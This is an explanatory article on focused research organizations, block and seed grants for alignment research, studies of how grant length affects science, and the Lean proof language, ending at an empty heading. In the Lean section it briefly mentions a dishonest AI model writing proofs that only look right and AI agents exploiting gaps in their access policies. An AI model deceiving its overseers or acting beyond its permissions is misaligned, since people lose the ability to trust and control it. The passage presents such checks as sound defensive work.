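# Focused research organizations and fixed-term block funding for AI safety research

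## What focused research organizations and block grants are

A focused research organization (FRO) is a non-profit that employs a full-time team for a limited number of years to reach one defined technical goal, usually a tool, dataset or method that other researchers will use. Its backers try to commit most of the money at the start. With block funding, a funder gives an organization a single budget for several years and lets it decide how to divide the money among projects. Both are alternatives to small grants that a team has to win again every year or so. Funders of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, have to choose among these options each time a new group asks for money.

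In the simplest case, a funder chooses between promising a new team four years of money and promising one year, followed by a review. A team of six researchers might cost $250,000 per person each year, including computing and office space (an invented figure). Four years of funding would total $6 million and give the team a runway of four years. Runway is how long an organization can pay its costs from money already promised or in the bank. One year of funding would total $1.5 million. Funders call this a seed grant, a small first grant to a new group that typically covers a few people for six to eighteen months. When the grant runs out, the funder makes a renewal decision on whether to give another. If the team wants three months' warning of a refusal, it needs results to show by month nine, and a researcher who joins in month four can count on eight months' pay. The one-year grant also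 puts $4.5 million less of the funder's money at risk on people who may never have worked together.

Many arrangements fall in between. The funder can split the $6 million into base funding, which is guaranteed, and conditional funding, which it releases only if the team meets stated conditions. These conditions are often milestones, which are results that both sides agree on in advance and use to judge progress. The funder can also give general support, which is money not tied to a named project, for one year or for five. The length of the funding and the freedom it allows are separate choices. An FRO gets long-term funding but not much freedom in how to use it. It also has a fixed term, a funding period with a stated end date, after which the organization closes, changes form or finds other money.

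### The founders' definition

The idea came out of neuroscience. Adam Marblestone, a research scientist, and two PhD students, Sam Rodriques and Andrew Payne, were working on brain mapping in Ed Boyden's lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to MIT (2025), their attempts to start large mapping projects convinced them that medium-sized engineering teams had no source of funding if their product was scientific infrastructure. Rodriques made this argument in the last chapter of a 2019 thesis, which called for a new structure, "like a company, but nonprofit and dedicated to science". In 2020 Marblestone took a fellowship at the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, and interviewed scientists in dozens of other fields, who described the same gap. Rodriques and Marblestone published the proposal as an essay, which helped attract philanthropic money. In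 2021 Marblestone, Anastasia Gamick and the former US technology official Tom Kalil used that money to found Convergent Research, a non-profit that finds, launches and helps govern FROs.

Convergent's first two focused research organizations were E11 Bio and Cultivarium. E11 Bio, which Payne leads, builds tools for mapping how brains are wired. Cultivarium makes more kinds of microorganism usable in synthetic biology. By June 2025, Convergent had helped create ten.

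In *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (2025), Marblestone and Gamick write that they looked for early projects with 10 to 30 full-time employees, a budget of $20–50 million and a duration of three to seven years. The middle of each range is 20 people for five years on $35 million, or $350,000 per person per year including equipment and overheads. Actual commitments fall within the budget range. *Focused Research Organizations* (Wu, 2023) cites a *Forbes* report of $50 million in philanthropic commitments for two new FROs, or about $25 million each. Even the smallest FRO would cost more than three times as much as the hypothetical four-year funding for six researchers, so an FRO for alignment would be a larger commitment as well as a longer one.

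The other half of the definition is that the product must make other people's experiments possible or much cheaper. Marblestone and Gamick's model is DNA sequencing. Over two decades, the cost of reading a million DNA base pairs fell from more than $5,000 to less than a penny, and the engineers had never anticipated many of the uses that followed. The publicly funded Human Genome Project, university research and industry together brought this about, a combination the founders regard as lucky. FROs are meant to produce smaller advances of this kind deliberately. E11 Bio, for example, aims to cut the cost of mapping brain wiring a hundredfold.

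### How an FRO starts, runs and ends

Convergent identifies a gap before looking for an organization to fill it. Scientists rarely write plans for a 20-person engineering project unprompted, because nobody has offered to fund one and they have papers to finish. So Convergent hires fellows, supports workshops and white papers, and asks researchers structured questions while talking to funders. Its staff adapt a search method from the innovation scholars Michael Nielsen and Kanjun Qiu. They map bottlenecks across fields, work out how each resulting technology could reach its users, and drop any project that an existing institution could do. Marblestone and Gamick estimate that perhaps 100 to 200 gaps across all of science remain after this screening.

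The other route is an open call, such as the one Convergent ran with the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder of high-risk research, on themes that included mathematics for safe AI. Nearly 100 teams applied, and five got places in a six-month residency to develop their plans. One of the concepts there is hardware-enabled governance for AI, which roughly means building features into chips so that outsiders can check or limit how people use them.

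Once Convergent has picked a project, it tries to raise as much of the budget as it can before launch, ideally from several funders who share the goal, because a team in the middle of fast work is badly placed to look for money. But the founders are also looking for ways to launch projects with "just enough resources to confront an initial set of challenges" and then decide whether a full-sized FRO makes sense. This is effectively a seed grant, possibly followed by a long one. Even the people most invested in long commitments now want a cheap test first, which weakens the case for treating the two as rivals.

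An FRO's own leaders run it day to day. Convergent sits on its board, deals with funders on its behalf, helps transfer its technology, and can press for a change of strategy or executives. A separate impact committee of outside experts advises on getting the product into use. The early proposals had fixed numerical milestones like those in contracts from DARPA, the US military's research agency, but the founders have since moved to a stable final goal and nearer-term goals that teams revise several times a year.

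Convergent asks each FRO team to plan early for where its tools will go when the funding ends. It labels the options with web suffixes, where a ".org" is a lasting foundation, a ".gov" is a state-funded public good, and a ".com" is a company. A larger project elsewhere might also absorb the technology, as a national brain-mapping effort could absorb E11 Bio's. Marblestone told MIT that a fair period for judging FROs is closer to ten years, and that they should be judged partly by the companies, partnerships and longer-lived initiatives that come out of them. A funder who accepts that timescale will have spent the whole grant years before learning whether it worked. Renewals are meant to prevent this, and an FRO's funder gives up most of that protection so that the team can plan.

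### "FRO-shaped" problems, and why alignment is a hard case

Marblestone and Gamick think most science does not need an FRO. They call a problem "FRO-shaped" when it needs a coordinated team, its solution is a public good, and it fits neither a university lab nor a start-up. Wu describes the products as "neither profitable nor publishable". Universities reward individual papers, which discourages large interdisciplinary teams and work that may yield nothing to publish. Companies have to charge for what they make, but a dataset or tool is most useful to science when everyone can use it free. Government research centres can do such work, but the founders think they are slow to assemble a new team around a newly noticed gap.

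Parallel Squared Technology Institute, a Convergent FRO, is a clear example. It works on proteomics, the large-scale measurement of proteins, and has described methods for analysing nearly 30 times as many samples at once. A professor could publish the core technique, but making it usable by hundreds of other labs takes years of engineering and user support, which no journal or investor pays for.

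Some alignment work also fits this pattern. One example is shared verification tools, which let a researcher specify a property that a program must have and prove that the program has it, while a computer checks every step. Building such tools takes mathematicians and software engineers years of working together, and competing AI companies could all use the result. Little of the work would count as a paper, and a firm that kept the tools to itself would lose most of their value, because proofs are more useful when everyone can check them in the same language. Convergent already has an FRO for one such language, Lean, and Marblestone and Gamick argue that AI help in proving theorems about software could make software more secure. A funder can also measure progress easily by tracking how large a program the tools can handle, how many hours a proof takes, and how many outside groups have adopted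 them.

An open theoretical question may fit a focused research organization less well. One example is what would justify concluding, from a model's behaviour in training, that it will keep pursuing the intended goals in situations that training never covered. Like the verification tools, an answer would be a public good that no start-up could sell. But the question doesn't clearly need a team of twenty. Two or three people at a university might answer it, and a good answer would be easy to publish. Nobody knows what form the answer will take, so nobody can write a sensible milestone for year three. Twenty salaried people with a five-year budget might make little progress until someone had the right idea.

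It does not clearly fail the test either. If someone found a promising definition, testing it on large models would take engineers and a great deal of computing, so the problem would begin to suit an FRO partway through. The two examples are also linked. Verification tools can prove that a system meets a specification, but somebody has to write the specification, and nobody has a satisfactory one for "pursues what its users intend". Much alignment research similarly has a tool-building part that an FRO could take on now and a conceptual part that determines whether the tools address the right problem.

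Alignment also fits the FRO model awkwardly. AI companies do some alignment research on their own models, so for each project a funder has to check the claim that no company will do the work. And AI systems change so much over three to seven years, a modest span in brain mapping, that a goal fixed at launch may no longer matter by the end. The founders' looser milestones help somewhat, but a team that is free to revise its final aim as well as its route works more like a block-funded group than an FRO.

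Marblestone and Gamick list controlling AI systems among the urgent problems that Convergent is now considering FROs for. The AI concepts that have come through the ARIA call so far are closer to tools than to theory, as the test would predict.

### Beside the block grant and the seed grant

Block funding allows for unpredictable research goals because the funder chooses only an institute and its leaders, who then choose the projects. The Scientist compares the newer US programmes to FROs and to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia Research Campus, which supports research teams under one roof. The best-known recent case for this kind of funding comes from Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. In *Using X-Labs to Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*, he argues that most federal science money goes to individual investigators for discrete,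 short projects, whereas ambitious AI work needs teams that can change direction as experiments unfold.

Zhang (2025), in *NSF to Issue Large, 'Flexible' Grants to Nontraditional Teams*, quotes Watney arguing that the "constant rat race" of thinking about a grant renewal one or two years off pushes scientists toward short-term, incremental work. This is an advocate's argument about incentives, not a measurement. Watney also concedes that when a funder makes one large grant instead of many small ones, it becomes more important to pick the right team, and the funder has to find a way to oversee people it has promised to leave alone.

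The arrangements differ as much in who controls the goal as in the amount of funding. The figures for the block-funded institute come from Watney's proposal for independent "X-Labs", but real institutes vary widely.

| | FRO | Block-funded institute | Seed grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | $20–50 million in total, 10–30 staff | $10–50 million a year for a proposed X-Lab | Pay for a few people |
| Length | Three to seven years, fixed term | Several years; seven for a proposed X-Lab | Six to eighteen months |
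| Scope | One technical goal | A field or theme, with projects that the institute picks | One project, or a new group's first work |
| Who may change the goal | The team and its board, in talks with the funders | The institute's leaders | The grantee in small ways; the funder at renewal |
| What happens at the end | The FRO closes or changes form, and its tools pass to a foundation, a government or a company | Review and renewal, or other funders | Renewal, other funders, or the group stops |

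### How governments took up the idea

By 2023 Britain's ARIA planned to fund FROs, which Wu called a first for any government. A separate British scheme, the Research Ventures Catalyst, later gave initial support to Bind Research, an FRO that studies how small molecules interact with disordered proteins. In the United States, Watney pushed for government funding. An early version of the plan, rebuilding.tech's *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, proposed 20 independent labs by 2026, each receiving $10–50 million a year reallocated from existing science agencies. Zhang reports that the August 2025 version had 25 labs receiving the same annual sums for seven years, or $1.75–8.75 billion in total. Its "X02" awards would fund projects that resemble FROs, and its "X03" block grants would fund bodies like Convergent that launch them. Marblestone and Gamick note that the White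 House's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended long-term agreements with FROs to speed up AI innovation and AI-enabled science. The White House's science policy report, *A New Golden Age*, likewise has federal agencies supporting "a new generation of mission-driven research organizations".

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, acted on this in December 2025. Its Tech Labs initiative would fund full-time teams outside universities so that, according to NSF (2025), they would not have to keep stopping to apply for more money with each new idea. Zhang reports that, under the terms at that point, each team would receive $10–50 million a year for at least four years. By May 2026 the programme had become X-Labs, and NSF announced $1.5 billion for it over ten years. That averages $150 million a year, enough for three labs at the top rate or fifteen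 at the bottom one. The total is less than Watney's plan would cost on its cheapest reading. Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs, told Ruiz (2026) in *A New Model for Science Funding* that he had followed the idea since the early discussions of FROs and was drawn by the chance to "bet on teams rather than bet on projects".

Most of an X-Lab's four years of funding is conditional. Under NSF's solicitation, a chosen team first gets up to $1.5 million for a Phase 0 of nine to twelve months. Teams that pass a go/no-go review then enter Phase 1, which provides up to $50 million a year for 24 to 36 months. Another review precedes Phase 2, whose length varies. NSF pays each invoice only after accepting the corresponding milestone. Through Phase 1, a team at the maximum would have $1.5 million in base funding and up to $150 million in conditional funding, so it would start with about 1% of the total and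 a runway similar to that of a large seed grant.

NSF offers teams independence from other institutions, but they still answer to NSF. A Phase 1 team has to show that it controls its own spending, hiring, research direction and intellectual property without a parent institution's approval, and that it can make decisions "in days not weeks". The team may also ask NSF to renegotiate its milestones.

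The purpose has shifted too. Marblestone and Gamick say FROs differ from efforts to carry a discovery across the "valley of death" between lab and market. But Erwin Gianchandani, who heads the NSF directorate in charge, told The Scientist that closing that gap was the goal. NSF wants platforms ready for private investment, and it excludes fields that already attract a lot of venture capital. It also excludes proposals that pursue several research directions without one clear mission, which would rule out a general alignment institute.

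Pierre Azoulay, an economist at MIT, responded to X-Labs in the journal *Science* by doubting that government money is the right way to expand independent labs. Other critics feared that the programme would take money from university grants, or worried that such independent teams would lack public accountability. Daniel Correa, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*, replied that the programme takes about 2% of NSF's research budget and draws on the directorate's own funds. He also pointed to what philanthropic FROs have already produced, including the largest map of drug–target interactions to date. That is decent evidence that FROs can deliver tools, but weaker evidence for a federal programme with different goals and a review after the first nine months.

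NSF originally expected to choose teams in the first half of 2026, but it published its first calls for proposals only in May. R&D World reported that Phase 0 would begin in December. On 3 December, NSF's programme page listed calls and webinars, including a webinar scheduled for January 2027, but no awards. A team that started in December would receive its first large payment in autumn 2027 at the earliest.

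An alignment team could not easily have been among the first recipients, because NSF accepts only proposals that fit a current topic. Its five topics for 2026 are scientific instruments, quantum systems, AI for physical systems, "From Sequence to Function" and "Computation at the Limit of Physics". In September, NSF asked the public to suggest more topics.

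## Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees: does longer funding change research?

The best-known evidence that long, forgiving funding makes scientists more inventive comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011). It compared leading American biologists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity that funds medical research, with similar scientists who relied mainly on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. The HHMI scientists went on to publish almost twice as many of the most heavily cited papers. It is hard to say how much of that difference came from the length of the funding, because HHMI's terms differ from NIH's in several other ways.

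### The two sets of terms

NIH's standard grant, the R01, pays for a project, usually for four or five years. A scientist proposes specific aims, and a panel of other scientists scores them. To renew the grant, the scientist has to compete again and show what the project produced. A failed project has little chance of renewal, and the panel's feedback tends to be limited.

HHMI funds individual scientists, who stay in their university labs but become HHMI employees. At the time of the study, each appointment lasted five years. Investigators can drop an unproductive line of work and spend the money on something else. HHMI typically renewed them at least once, so a poor first few years rarely ended the support, and it phased out funding over two years for anyone it turned down. Its reviewers, eminent scientists, gave detailed comments. The awards were also larger than a typical NIH grant.

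HHMI chooses exceptional people, so comparing them with the average NIH grantee would not separate the effect of the funding from the effect of selection. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared 73 scientists HHMI appointed in the 1990s with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships, in the same fields. They used each scientist's age, field and publication record to estimate how likely an HHMI appointment had been, and gave more weight to the prizewinners who looked most like appointees. Then they compared how each group's output changed after the appointment date, a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts any gap that already existed between the groups.

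In Azoulay and colleagues' preferred estimates, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's total number of papers by 39%, the number in the top 1% by citations by 96%, and the number of flops by 35%. A flop is a paper cited less, after adjusting for its age, than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment. To measure changes of topic, they used the keywords that librarians attach to medical papers. The HHMI scientists' keywords were newer and differed more from those on their own earlier work, and a wider range of journals cited their papers.

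HHMI may simply have picked better scientists. Its committees read research plans and knew the candidates' reputations, so they may have spotted people who were about to do excellent work for reasons that didn't show in their publication records. Weighting corrects only for differences that appear in those records.

The increase in flops is weaker evidence than it seems against the worry that HHMI merely picked future stars. A committee that did so should have ended up with fewer weak papers. But with 39% more papers and 35% more flops, the share of papers that flopped hardly changed, while the share in the top 1% rose by about 40%. (This is a rough calculation, because the estimates come from separate regressions.) This pattern fits scientists who had more money and took about the same risks as before better than it fits scientists who were simply better at everything. The change of topics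 is more direct evidence of exploring, although HHMI might also have favoured people who were already about to move into a new field.

Even if selection explains none of the result, the study measures the combined effect of everything the Howard Hughes program offers. Along with longer terms, investigators got more money, freedom to switch projects, a lenient first review and a famous name, which may itself attract citations. A funder who gave an alignment team five years of money for a fixed list of deliverables would be copying only the longer term.

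### Why tolerating early failure can pay

Gustavo Manso, the third author, had a theory of which parts of the package should matter. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso 2011) starts with a researcher choosing between a conventional method with known odds and a new method that will probably disappoint at first but might turn out better. Economists call the first choice exploitation and the second exploration. The funder sees whether the work succeeds but not which method the researcher used.

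A simple example with invented odds shows how it works. A researcher works for two periods. The conventional method succeeds 50% of the time. The new method has a 45% chance of working on the first try. If it works, its chance of working again rises to 70%. If it fails, its chance falls to about 25%, so a sensible researcher goes back to the conventional method. A researcher who does no real work still succeeds 25% of the time.

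| Plan over two periods | Succeeds in the first | Succeeds in the second | Succeeds in both | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional method both times | 50% | 50% | 25% | 1.00 |
| New method first, kept only if it works | 45% | 59% | 32% | 1.04 |
| No real work | 25% | 25% | 6% | 0.50 |

The new method produces slightly more successes in total, so the funder should prefer it. But if the funder stops paying after a first-period failure, as it might with annual renewals, a researcher who uses the conventional method has a 50% chance of keeping the job, and one who tries the new method has a 45% chance. A bonus for early success also favors the conventional method. If the funder instead guarantees both periods and rewards success in the second, a researcher who starts with the new method has a 59% chance of the reward, compared with 50% for one who stays with the conventional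 method. The guarantee removes the penalty for an early failure, and the late reward gives the researcher a reason to use what they learned in the first period.

Long commitment matters here because the funder pays the later reward for something the researcher did earlier. A funder who writes a new contract each period can reward only that period's result. Paying for a first-period success favours the conventional method, and paying for a first-period failure favours idleness, since researchers who do nothing are the most likely to fail. Manso proves that short contracts can still produce exploration, but only if the new method's burden on the researcher, in effort or tedium, is low enough. With the odds in the table, Manso's formula requires that burden to be less than about 98% of the conventional method's. When the new method's first-try chance of success is only 30%, as in Manso's own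 illustration, the limit drops to about 28%. So researchers who enjoy a mildly risky project may well pursue it on one-year grants, while a long shot is much more likely to need a long-term commitment.

Exploring isn't always worth the funder's money, though. At that 30% chance, the new method yields 0.86 expected successes over two periods against 1.00 for the conventional one, so a funder with a two-period horizon should prefer the conventional one. The first-try chance would have to exceed about 42% for exploring to yield more. Over a longer horizon, exploring does better because the researcher can keep using what they learn. With Manso's odds, it comes out ahead by the fifth period at the latest. It also comes out ahead sooner when a whole team can use the discovery, as is roughly the case with a public tool or dataset.

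In Manso's model, the threat of losing funding helps if the main danger is that the researcher will coast, but hurts if it is that the researcher will play safe. Manso also shows that a funder who wants exploration has to tell the researcher how the work is going, with no punishment attached, so that the researcher can abandon a bad method in time.

This argument assumes that the funder cannot see what the researcher is doing. A funder who could see it perfectly would not need to pay by results. Funders of small fields can see some of it by reading drafts and talking to the team every month, and those who do have less need for a long contract to get risky work. The model also treats money as the researcher's only reward, though scientists care about much else. Still, in a laboratory experiment that Manso cites, payment that tolerated early failure and rewarded later success encouraged innovation.

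If the theory holds at NIH, panels should be less willing to renew risky work. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, tested this on more than 100,000 R01 renewal cycles between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk-taking in four ways: whether a grant produced extreme outcomes, whether its papers disrupted earlier work, whether the scientist had moved away from past topics, and whether the work stood out from others in the field. On every measure, NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates, even with controls for investigator, grant and institution. The penalty was larger for novice investigators and in newer areas of research.

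This is an association, and some of those refusals may have been right, since it is sensible to drop a failed method. But in Manso's model, the researcher drops the method and keeps the job. An R01 renewal ties the scientist's support to the project, so a panel that correctly ends a project can also end the lab's funding. HHMI separates the two decisions by funding people. The larger penalty for novices and new areas matters most for alignment, because the field and many of its teams are new.

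### What professors say they would do with more time

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) used a survey experiment to try to isolate the effect of changing only a grant's length, which neither the HHMI study nor the renewal data show. They were motivated partly by HHMI's decision to lengthen its terms from five years to seven, on the grounds that stable support lets researchers take more risk. They emailed about 132,000 professors at roughly 150 US universities and analysed replies from 4,175 who did research, in fields from engineering to history. Only about 3% of those contacted answered, but their funding and publication records were close to everyone else's.

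Each professor imagined suddenly receiving a grant of random size, from $100,000 to $2 million, and random length, from two to ten years. The professor then chose the two most important changes the grant would make possible from five options: riskier projects, faster work, new directions, larger versions of current projects, or more accurate results. Because size and length were random, better scientists were not more likely to get larger or longer grants, which removes the main weakness of the HHMI comparison.

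On average, longer grants did not make professors significantly more likely to choose riskier projects, but the effect differed by tenure status. Each doubling of a grant's length raised willingness to take risks by about seven percentage points more among tenured professors than among untenured ones. Myers and Tham suggest that longer grants encourage risk only in people who already have job security or a reputation they can put at risk. A longer grant doesn't change the fixed date of an untenured professor's tenure review.

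Longer grants made professors care less about speed. Each doubling of a grant's length cut the share who chose faster work, which averaged 36%, by about four percentage points. Larger grants led professors to expand what they were already doing, and weaker evidence suggested that smaller grants led them in new directions. All the effects were small. Myers and Tham estimate that changing a grant's size or length by 15–30%, about the usual range for funders, would shift the probability of choosing any one strategy by one or two percentage points.

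Small, short grants can also pay for risky work, according to researchers who received them. Austria's 1000 Ideas programme gives speculative projects €50,000–175,000 for up to two years. The Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research* reports that grantees described publishing new methods, unexpected findings and insights from alternative routes. The report leaves open whether this reflects the level of risk the programme chose. A project that produces something publishable within two years even when it goes wrong may not be very risky.

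Myers and Tham's second experiment measured how much money professors would trade for a longer grant. Each professor saw a shorter grant of a stated size and a longer grant with the amount left blank, and filled in the amount that would make the two equally attractive. On average, the shorter grant was $782,000 over three and a half years, the longer one ran for eight years, and professors filled in $607,000 for the longer grant.

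To estimate from the answers how researchers trade money for time, Myers and Tham assumed that a grant of amount *A* and duration *D* is worth *A*<sup>γ</sup>*D*<sup>1−γ</sup> to a researcher, multiplied by a constant for how much that person values grants. They estimated γ at about 0.77, which means that a 1% increase in money was worth about three and a half times as much as a 1% increase in time. Around the average grant, a professor would give up about $57,000, or 7% of the money, for one more year. By the same formula, a professor would value about $810,000 over eight years as much as $1 million over four years.

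In the experiment, a longer grant spread a fixed sum over more years. But an alignment funder choosing between one year and four for a new team is usually choosing between $1.5 million and $6 million, as with the invented team of six, and any professor in the survey would have chosen the $6 million. The survey shows that stretching the same money over a longer period is worth little to people who already have salaries. On average, grants paid $25,000 of these professors' $157,000 salaries, and they had about $430,000 in other research money already guaranteed over the next five years.

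In 2015, one NIH institute introduced MIRA awards, which gave researchers about 30% more time and 10–20% less money. Some researchers welcomed the stability, while others feared they would have to lay people off. Myers and Tham's estimates imply that this change would shift recipients' use of any given research strategy by only about one percentage point. They think grant terms matter more by influencing who applies than by changing how recipients work.

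That could partly explain the HHMI result too, but the two results do not flatly contradict each other. HHMI's changes were far larger than 30%, and it mostly chose scientists with secure or nearly secure jobs, the group in which Myers and Tham did find an effect. Their survey also left out the leniency of the next review, which is central to Manso's theory. The survey's weakness is that nobody received any money. People may misjudge what they would do with a grant, and a professor who ticks "riskier projects" may have quite cautious ones in mind.

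### Competitive and block funding in Japan

Research in Japan has tested the other half of the choice, the freedom to decide what to work on. Japanese researchers get some money from their universities' budgets, which come largely from the government, and also compete for grants for particular projects. The university money is block funding in the sense that no outside panel approves each idea. *Funding model and creativity in science* (Wang, Lee and Walsh, 2018) matched survey answers from a large sample of Japanese researchers with the papers their projects produced to see which kind of money had led to more novel work.

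They found that, on average, projects on competitive grants produced more novel papers than projects on block funding. But the advantage held only for high-status researchers, such as senior and male scientists. Among junior and female researchers, competitive funding was associated with less novel work than block funding. In a conference abstract for the same study, Walsh, Lee and Wang conclude that competitive selection is less receptive to novel ideas from low-status researchers.

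In the Japanese data, established scientists did well under competition, while researchers without a reputation gained from stable money. That fits the larger renewal penalty that Azoulay and Greenblatt found for novices, in another country and with a different method. One reading is that panels will trust a famous professor with an odd idea, so junior researchers learn to propose something safe. The data can't fully establish this, because nobody assigned the funding at random and researchers may save their boldest plans for whichever source suits them. The data also leave out novel work that never reached a journal. Still, the study gives funders a reason to offer block funding to researchers who aren't yet eminent.

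The block funding in the study differs from what a philanthropist might give a new institute. It was routine support for people a university had already hired, and they kept it when a project failed. An institute's leaders would still have to divide up the money, and if they judge newcomers no better than a national panel does, the same bias could reappear.

### What a gap at renewal costs

Even an approved renewal can do damage if the money arrives late. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, looked only at R01 grants that NIH renewed between 2005 and 2018. About one in five had a gap of more than 30 days between the old funding and the new, and half of those gaps lasted longer than 88 days. Late federal budgets caused some of the delays, and applicants who had to revise and resubmit were more likely to have a gap.

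Tham and colleagues used payment records from 33 universities to identify everyone paid from a lab's grants in the year before the R01 expired. They then used confidential tax and earnings records to compare staff in labs whose funding was interrupted with staff in labs whose funding arrived on time. The two groups had been on similar paths beforehand. If anything, the interrupted labs had been more productive, publishing about 12 papers a year compared with nine, so weaker performance before the interruption doesn't explain what happened afterward.

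About 4,200 of these people worked in labs with a single R01. Over the five years after an interruption, they were three percentage points more likely than uninterrupted staff to have no job in the United States. The share of uninterrupted staff without a US job rose by about eight points in the same period, so interruptions made that rise nearly 40% larger. The effect was six points for graduate students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a PhD), and there was no effect for faculty.

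About half of those who left US employment because of a funding gap seem to have left the country, since they don't appear in the 2020 census, and most published much less afterwards. People who stayed employed in the United States after a gap ended up earning about 20% less than colleagues whose funding was continuous.

These effects are large for the people involved but modest for a lab, since an interrupted single-grant lab had about eight members and three percentage points is one extra person out of US work for every four interrupted labs. Immediately after an interruption, staff were about five points less likely to be working at a US university. After two years the uninterrupted staff had left at the same rate, so the interruption had mostly brought forward departures that would have happened anyway. Early departures can still harm a lab in the middle of an experiment, and the lab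 heads whom Tham and colleagues interviewed regretted losing "really good people".

Staff seem to leave more because they don't know whether they will have a job than because of how long the money stops. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than gaps of one to three months. Interruptions had no measurable effect on the 13,500 people in labs with more than one R01, presumably because the lab head could move salaries onto another grant. One technician found another post before the lab's renewal came through. Another lab's head had to give staff six months' warning under a union contract if the money was not yet certain, so the trouble starts well before any gap.

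The estimates leave out much of the harm renewal causes, because they exclude labs that NIH turned down and the effect of worry in labs whose money eventually came on time. But the multiple-grant result suggests that long funding isn't the only remedy. All the grants in the study were ordinary ones, and having a second grant that expired at a different time protected staff very well.

### What carries over to alignment groups

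The finding about staff probably applies best to AI safety. A young alignment group with one main funder is much like a lab with one R01, except that it may face renewal every year instead of every four or five. If its renewals ran late as often as NIH's, a group on one-year grants would have about an even chance of at least one funding gap in four years. Private funders may well renew grants faster. But AI researchers have many well-paid alternatives, so they would suffer less from a gap than a biology postdoc does and would probably leave sooner.

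A cheaper fix than a four-year grant may also be enough for this problem. For the hypothetical team of six, a promise of three months' extra pay if a renewal is late would cost at most $375,000. It would cover the median NIH gap, provided the funder made the promise before staff began to look for other jobs, but it would not make the team more adventurous.

It is much less certain whether longer funding makes alignment researchers bolder. HHMI investigators had years of strong publications behind them when they were chosen, and a university job to fall back on if HHMI later dropped them. Founders of a new organization usually have neither. Myers and Tham's tenure result could apply to founders in opposite ways. A founder resembles an untenured professor, and longer grants did not make untenured professors more willing to take risks. But an untenured professor's job depends on a tenure committee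 that the grant cannot influence, whereas a founder's job depends on the grant itself, so four years of guaranteed funding might affect a founder somewhat as tenure affects a professor. Nobody has tested this, and a founder who will need new money in year five may start avoiding risks in year three.

The HHMI evidence is a better guide to funding an alignment researcher with a strong record than to funding teams the funder doesn't know. An unfamiliar team is more likely to drift, and Manso's theory gives the threat of termination a useful role in that case. But panels in Japan and at NIH appear to judge newcomers' unusual ideas harshly, so early reviews are most likely to go wrong for the teams where they are most reasonable. A funder could try to avoid this by first reviewing whether a new team is working well and learning quickly, and judging its results later. This would resemble HHMI's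 gentle first review, but for people who have not yet earned HHMI's confidence.

Citations are also a poor measure of success for much AI safety research. The best evidence for HHMI's terms is a count of papers in the top 1% by citations. An alignment group might produce a testing tool that three AI companies use and few academics cite, or a heavily cited method that fails on the next generation of models. The HHMI result is therefore weak evidence about whether longer funding would make alignment research more useful. It is even weaker evidence about FROs, which have a fixed goal and a team of engineers, because the HHMI investigators' great advantage was the freedom to abandon a goal.

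Professors with longer grants cared less about working fast. That may be good in biology, but an answer in alignment research may be much less useful if it arrives after companies have deployed the systems it concerns. A funder who expects this should count slower work as a drawback of long funding.

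## The Lean Focused Research Organization

The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO) develops Lean, a programming language in which a person or an AI system writes a mathematical proof and a computer checks every step. Its five-year mission began in July 2023, and Lean is more directly relevant to AI safety than any other existing FRO's product. The studies of longer grants are a poor guide to the Lean FRO because they followed biologists and university professors, while its field changes every few months.

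### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013 while working at Microsoft. A user states a theorem in Lean's exact notation and proves it with commands called tactics, which simplify what remains to be proved until nothing is left. Lean turns the result into a step-by-step proof and passes it to the kernel, a program of about 8,000 lines that accepts a proof only if every step follows.

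In an example from *Lean* (De Moura, 2026), a user defines an odd number as one equal to 2*k* + 1 for some *k*, then claims that 3 is odd because *k* can be 2. Lean's kernel rejects the proof because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. As long as the kernel is sound, the tactics and any AI that uses them can make mistakes without putting the result at risk.

Most proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. By May 2026 it had more than 270,000 theorems from over 750 contributors. The FRO supports Mathlib with staff time and engineering, but a separate community runs the library.

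### What checked proofs offer AI safety

AI systems can write proofs and programs much faster than people can read them, and a mistaken or dishonest model may write something that only looks right. With Lean, people can rely on the work without trusting the model or following its reasoning, as long as they read the statement it proved, decide that it is what they wanted, and run the checker. The blog post *who watches the watchers* describes how ten AI agents built their own version of zlib, a data-compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is about compressing data and then decompressing it. A reader can judge that theorem without reading the agents' code, but anything the theorems leave out, possibly including the program's memory use, is still unproved.

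Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, uses Lean to help limit what AI agents can do. One of its services for running agents has a policy language that sets their boundaries, and AWS uses Lean to prove that the language works correctly, according to Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*. Byron Cook, who founded the AWS group behind this work, told the magazine that the scariest failures come from a subtle gap in an agent's policy that authorises it to do something its designers never intended. He said formal verification eliminates this risk.

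A correct policy language enforces a policy as written, including any gap the designers left in it. Formal proof will expose such a gap only if somebody states the property it violates, for instance that the agent can never read payroll records, and tries to prove that the policy guarantees it.

The running software can also differ from what the proof covers. AWS engineers prove properties of a Lean model of Cedar, the company's language for specifying who may do what in a computer system. The model is about a tenth the size of the production code. The proofs cover only the model, so the engineers also run about 100 million random tests a night to check whether the production code behaves the same way.

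So far, Lean is most useful to AI safety for checking what AI systems produce and for securing the software around them. It cannot yet be used to prove that a model's goals are the intended ones, because there is no specification to prove this against.

### Terms and backers

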